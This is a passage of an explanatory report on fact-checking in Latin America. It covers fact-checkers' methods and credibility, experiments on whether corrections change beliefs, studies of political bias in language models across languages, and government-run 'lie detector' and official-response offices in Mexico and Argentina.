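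Fact-checkers reply that anyone can inspect their methods. Chequeado's *Public discourse fact-checking method* (2021) tells staff to consult the original source where possible, then the people involved or affected, then official sources and then alternative ones. This partly answers the objection about government data, because official sources are only one of several kinds consulted. For viral content, the ratings are "true", "false", "misleading" and "unsupported", which covers claims that nobody can prove.

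Colombiacheck and La Silla Vacía have signed the IFCN's code of principles, which commits them to non-partisanship, open corrections and transparent sources (Rodríguez-Pérez, 2021). The IFCN uses external assessors to review whether organisations comply.

Published methods are a safeguard because critics can repeat a check and find mistakes. But confirming that a newsroom has a corrections policy doesn't show whether it wrongly rates one party's accurate claims more often than another's. Newtral has published rules, and its staff still applied them loosely. A better review would give a second team a sample of old claims without the speakers' names and compare its verdicts with the originals. X's bridging algorithm avoids the need for a neutral judge, but it doesn't test accuracy.

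### Whom voters trust

InternetLab's *Contribuição sobre as estratégias de verificação de informação na América Latina* (2025) describes a July 2024 survey with 6,065 responses from 19 countries. Nine in ten respondents thought it was good for platforms to warn that a story might be false or manipulated. Only 19% fully agreed that the warnings were effective, mainly because respondents thought platforms labelled too little. InternetLab doesn't separate the answers by political side, so the results can't show whether one side is more suspicious of the warnings.

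In an experiment shortly before Argentina's 2021 legislative elections, reported in *The fact-checking dilemma*, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025) showed 5,757 people a tweet about COVID-19 cases, followed by a Chequeado post that correctly confirmed or refuted it. Both verdicts could be accurate because the news site Infobae had posted the same words twice. According to the team's 2022 draft, *Doubt the Messenger*, the tweet said that Argentina had recorded its highest daily number of cases, which was false in October 2020 and true in May 2021.

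The draft also shows how to separate a news organisation's perceived position from readers' own politics. Respondents placed themselves and each organisation on a scale from 1 (very progressive) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers then fitted a line for each camp. For the newspaper La Nación, with x as the respondent's own position, the lines were:

government supporters: perceived position = 7.406 − 0.559x

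opposition supporters: perceived position = 3.58 + 0.209x

The most progressive government supporters (x = 1) therefore put La Nación at about 6.8, while opposition supporters in the middle of the scale (x = 4) put it at 4.4. The lines cross where x is about 5.0, where both camps would place the newspaper at 4.6, or slightly conservative. For Chequeado, the equivalent point was close to the centre, and perceptions depended less on the reader's politics. Opposition supporters gave Chequeado slightly fewer stars for quality.

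The survey measures reputation, so a biased fact-checker could still look neutral to readers who had never compared its verdicts with the evidence. It also predates Javier Milei's presidency and sorted voters between the two older coalitions, so it doesn't show what his supporters think now.

Compared with people who hadn't yet seen a verdict, those who saw one that suited their side rated Chequeado higher and placed it closer to their own views. An unwelcome verdict also raised the rating but had no significant effect on where people placed it. The draft's summary emphasised a loss of reputation from unwelcome verdicts, but that loss was relative to welcome ones. One reason for caution, suggested in the draft, is that people may like checks about COVID-19 more than checks on politicians. A verdict on alleged electoral fraud could be less popular.

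### Do corrections change beliefs?

A fact-checker can have a good reputation without changing what anyone believes. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested whether fact-checks change beliefs, running the experiment simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Chequeado was the partner organisation in Argentina. Of the 22 fact-checks used, the two on salt water as a remedy for COVID-19 and on "global cooling" ran in all four countries, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics.

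On average, a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the claim without a correction increased belief by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The 0.59-point figure combines data from all four countries, so it isn't an estimate for Argentina alone.

Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021) reports that the checks made beliefs more accurate regardless of political affiliation. Full Fact helped set up the study and had an interest in the result, but the partners had agreed to publish whatever they found.

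A newer trial, *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), found a smaller effect among 10,600 people, including samples in Brazil, Mexico and Peru. In every country, participants either saw claims that the Gates Foundation profited from vaccines and that mRNA vaccines altered DNA, or only answered questions about them. Each country also had its own claim. In Peru, it was that the vaccines contained new variants of the disease.

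Corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with about 15% in the earlier study. People at all levels of ideology became more accurate, but those most sceptical of vaccines improved least. Two weeks later, about 39% of the gain remained, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The team couldn't recontact participants in Peru.

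The corrections had no detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but its result is a reason not to assume that correcting a belief changes behaviour. Someone may accept that a fraud rumour is false and still distrust the vote count, or stay at home on election day.

Both experiments showed participants the correction, and in the ten-country trial they couldn't immediately skip a video. Amado and Waisbord object that in ordinary life people may never see a fact-check or may scroll past it. People also prefer to share fact-checks that suit their side, according to EGAP's *Truth be Told*, a summary of research on Argentina's 2019 election. In the 2021 experiment, the "false" verdict on the tweet suited the government, and 35% of government supporters were willing to share it, compared with 20% of opposition supporters.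 Corrections can therefore mostly reach people who already agree with them, even if they work on everyone who reads them.

Professional fact-checkers wrote the corrections in both trials. Neither trial compared these corrections with a chatbot's answer or with a label that software had copied to a near-identical post, so the results don't show whether voters would believe either of those as readily.

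### Political leaning in language models

Researchers have tested language models for political leaning mostly by looking at how they write about issues or respond to politicians' names. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured whether models attached positive or negative sentiment to named politicians in several languages. The models consistently favoured politicians of the left and centre over those of the right and far right, and larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones.

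The study used ParlGov, a database that mainly covers parties in Europe and other wealthy democracies, to place politicians on a finer scale. The results are therefore weak evidence about Latin America, where a movement such as Peronism has included both left and right. A model could also describe a politician unfavorably and still judge his claims correctly.

The language of the question may matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple program to tell the model's arguments in favour from its arguments against, then used it to see which side the model's supposedly neutral passages resembled more.

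Language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in those neutral passages as the choice of model did, so an audit in English would be a poor guide to the same model's answers in Spanish. The models also tended to shift in similar ways, so a newsroom that found a slant in Spanish couldn't expect to remove it by switching suppliers.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with a political questionnaire in Spanish, English and French, then repeated it after telling them to answer with one of five Argentine political identities (*peronista*, *radical*, *libertario*, *macrista* or *kirchnerista*). Qwen-2.5 showed no clear difference between languages when it answered without an identity, but its Spanish and English answers differed with two of the five identities. This result is relevant to chatbots that know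 a user's politics, but the study didn't measure how models judge facts.

Chequeado came closer to that when it tested chatbots on Milei's speech. For claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, it checked whether answers began "it is true, but" or "it is false, although". It found no consistent tendency in any system, and the same question could get a favourable answer for one user and a critical one for another. But all 14 claims came from Milei. Detecting partisan bias, a difference in how a system treats each side, would require asking the same systems about comparable claims by his opponents.

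### When the judge is a contestant

An independent fact-checker may favour one side in a political dispute, but a government that rates claims about itself is a party to the dispute. Electoral authorities have a milder conflict of interest when they monitor rumours about their own work.

In Mexico, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's morning press conferences included a segment called "Quién es quién en las mentiras de la semana" ("Who's who in the lies of the week"). Data Noticias documented several errors in the segment's first edition. The presenter called the journalist Joaquín López-Dóriga a spokesman for Televisa, which he had left in 2016, and wrongly attributed a story on spying to the columnist Héctor de Mauleón. Tardáguila reports in *Fact-checking service steals name, fails to check AMLO's facts* that a separate state service used the name "Verificado", which independent fact-checkers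 had made well known, and failed to check the president's statements.

Under López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, the coordinator of the government's Infodemia project presents a weekly "lie detector," San Miguel Times reported. Some of its corrections are easy to confirm, such as its 2026 statement that the government had announced a visit by the Korean band BTS in January. But it also rejected television reports of immigration raids in Mexico City, describing the operations as cooperation that the city authorities had requested. El Cronista's *Confirmado, el gobierno de México pasará por su detector de mentiras* gives both examples. Because the government was the accused party in the reports of raids, an independent checker would have looked for migrants and witnesses.

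Argentina's government launched its Oficina de Respuesta Oficial ("Office of Official Response") on X on 5 February 2026, and the account had around 43,000 followers within hours, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Office of Official Response* (2026). It resembles the Trump administration's "Rapid Response 47" account. A bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies quotes the Argentine office's stated purpose, which includes exposing "las operaciones de los medios y la casta política" ("the operations of the media and the political caste"). "Caste" is President Milei's word for the established politicians he campaigns against, so his opponents are among the office's stated targets.

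The deputy Marcela Pagano formally asked the government to explain the criteria, resources and funding of Milei's "response office". Even PRO, the party of Milei's ally Mauricio Macri, objected that the state should not fabricate the truth. Chequeado argued that governments can't verify news because they are an involved party, according to WINK News' *Milei creates the public office of the official truth*. Quaglia (2026) writes in *Una respuesta a la "oficina de respuesta"* that the office recycles mechanisms already tried in Argentina, so the idea isn't confined to Milei's side of politics.

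A government is entitled to answer its critics, but a government service that checks only attacks on the government has zero recall for the government's own falsehoods, however accurate its verdicts are. Such a service also starts with little credibility in much of the region. The OECD's *Trust and information integrity in Latin America and the Caribbean* found that 35% of Latin Americans trust their national government, compared with 42% who trust the news media.

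Automated tools could make this problem worse. If a chatbot or claim-matching program treated the Argentine office's posts as ordinary fact-checks, it would send Milei's version to anyone who asked about a claim against him. Developers can prevent this by storing such posts as statements from an interested party, alongside evidence from independent sources.
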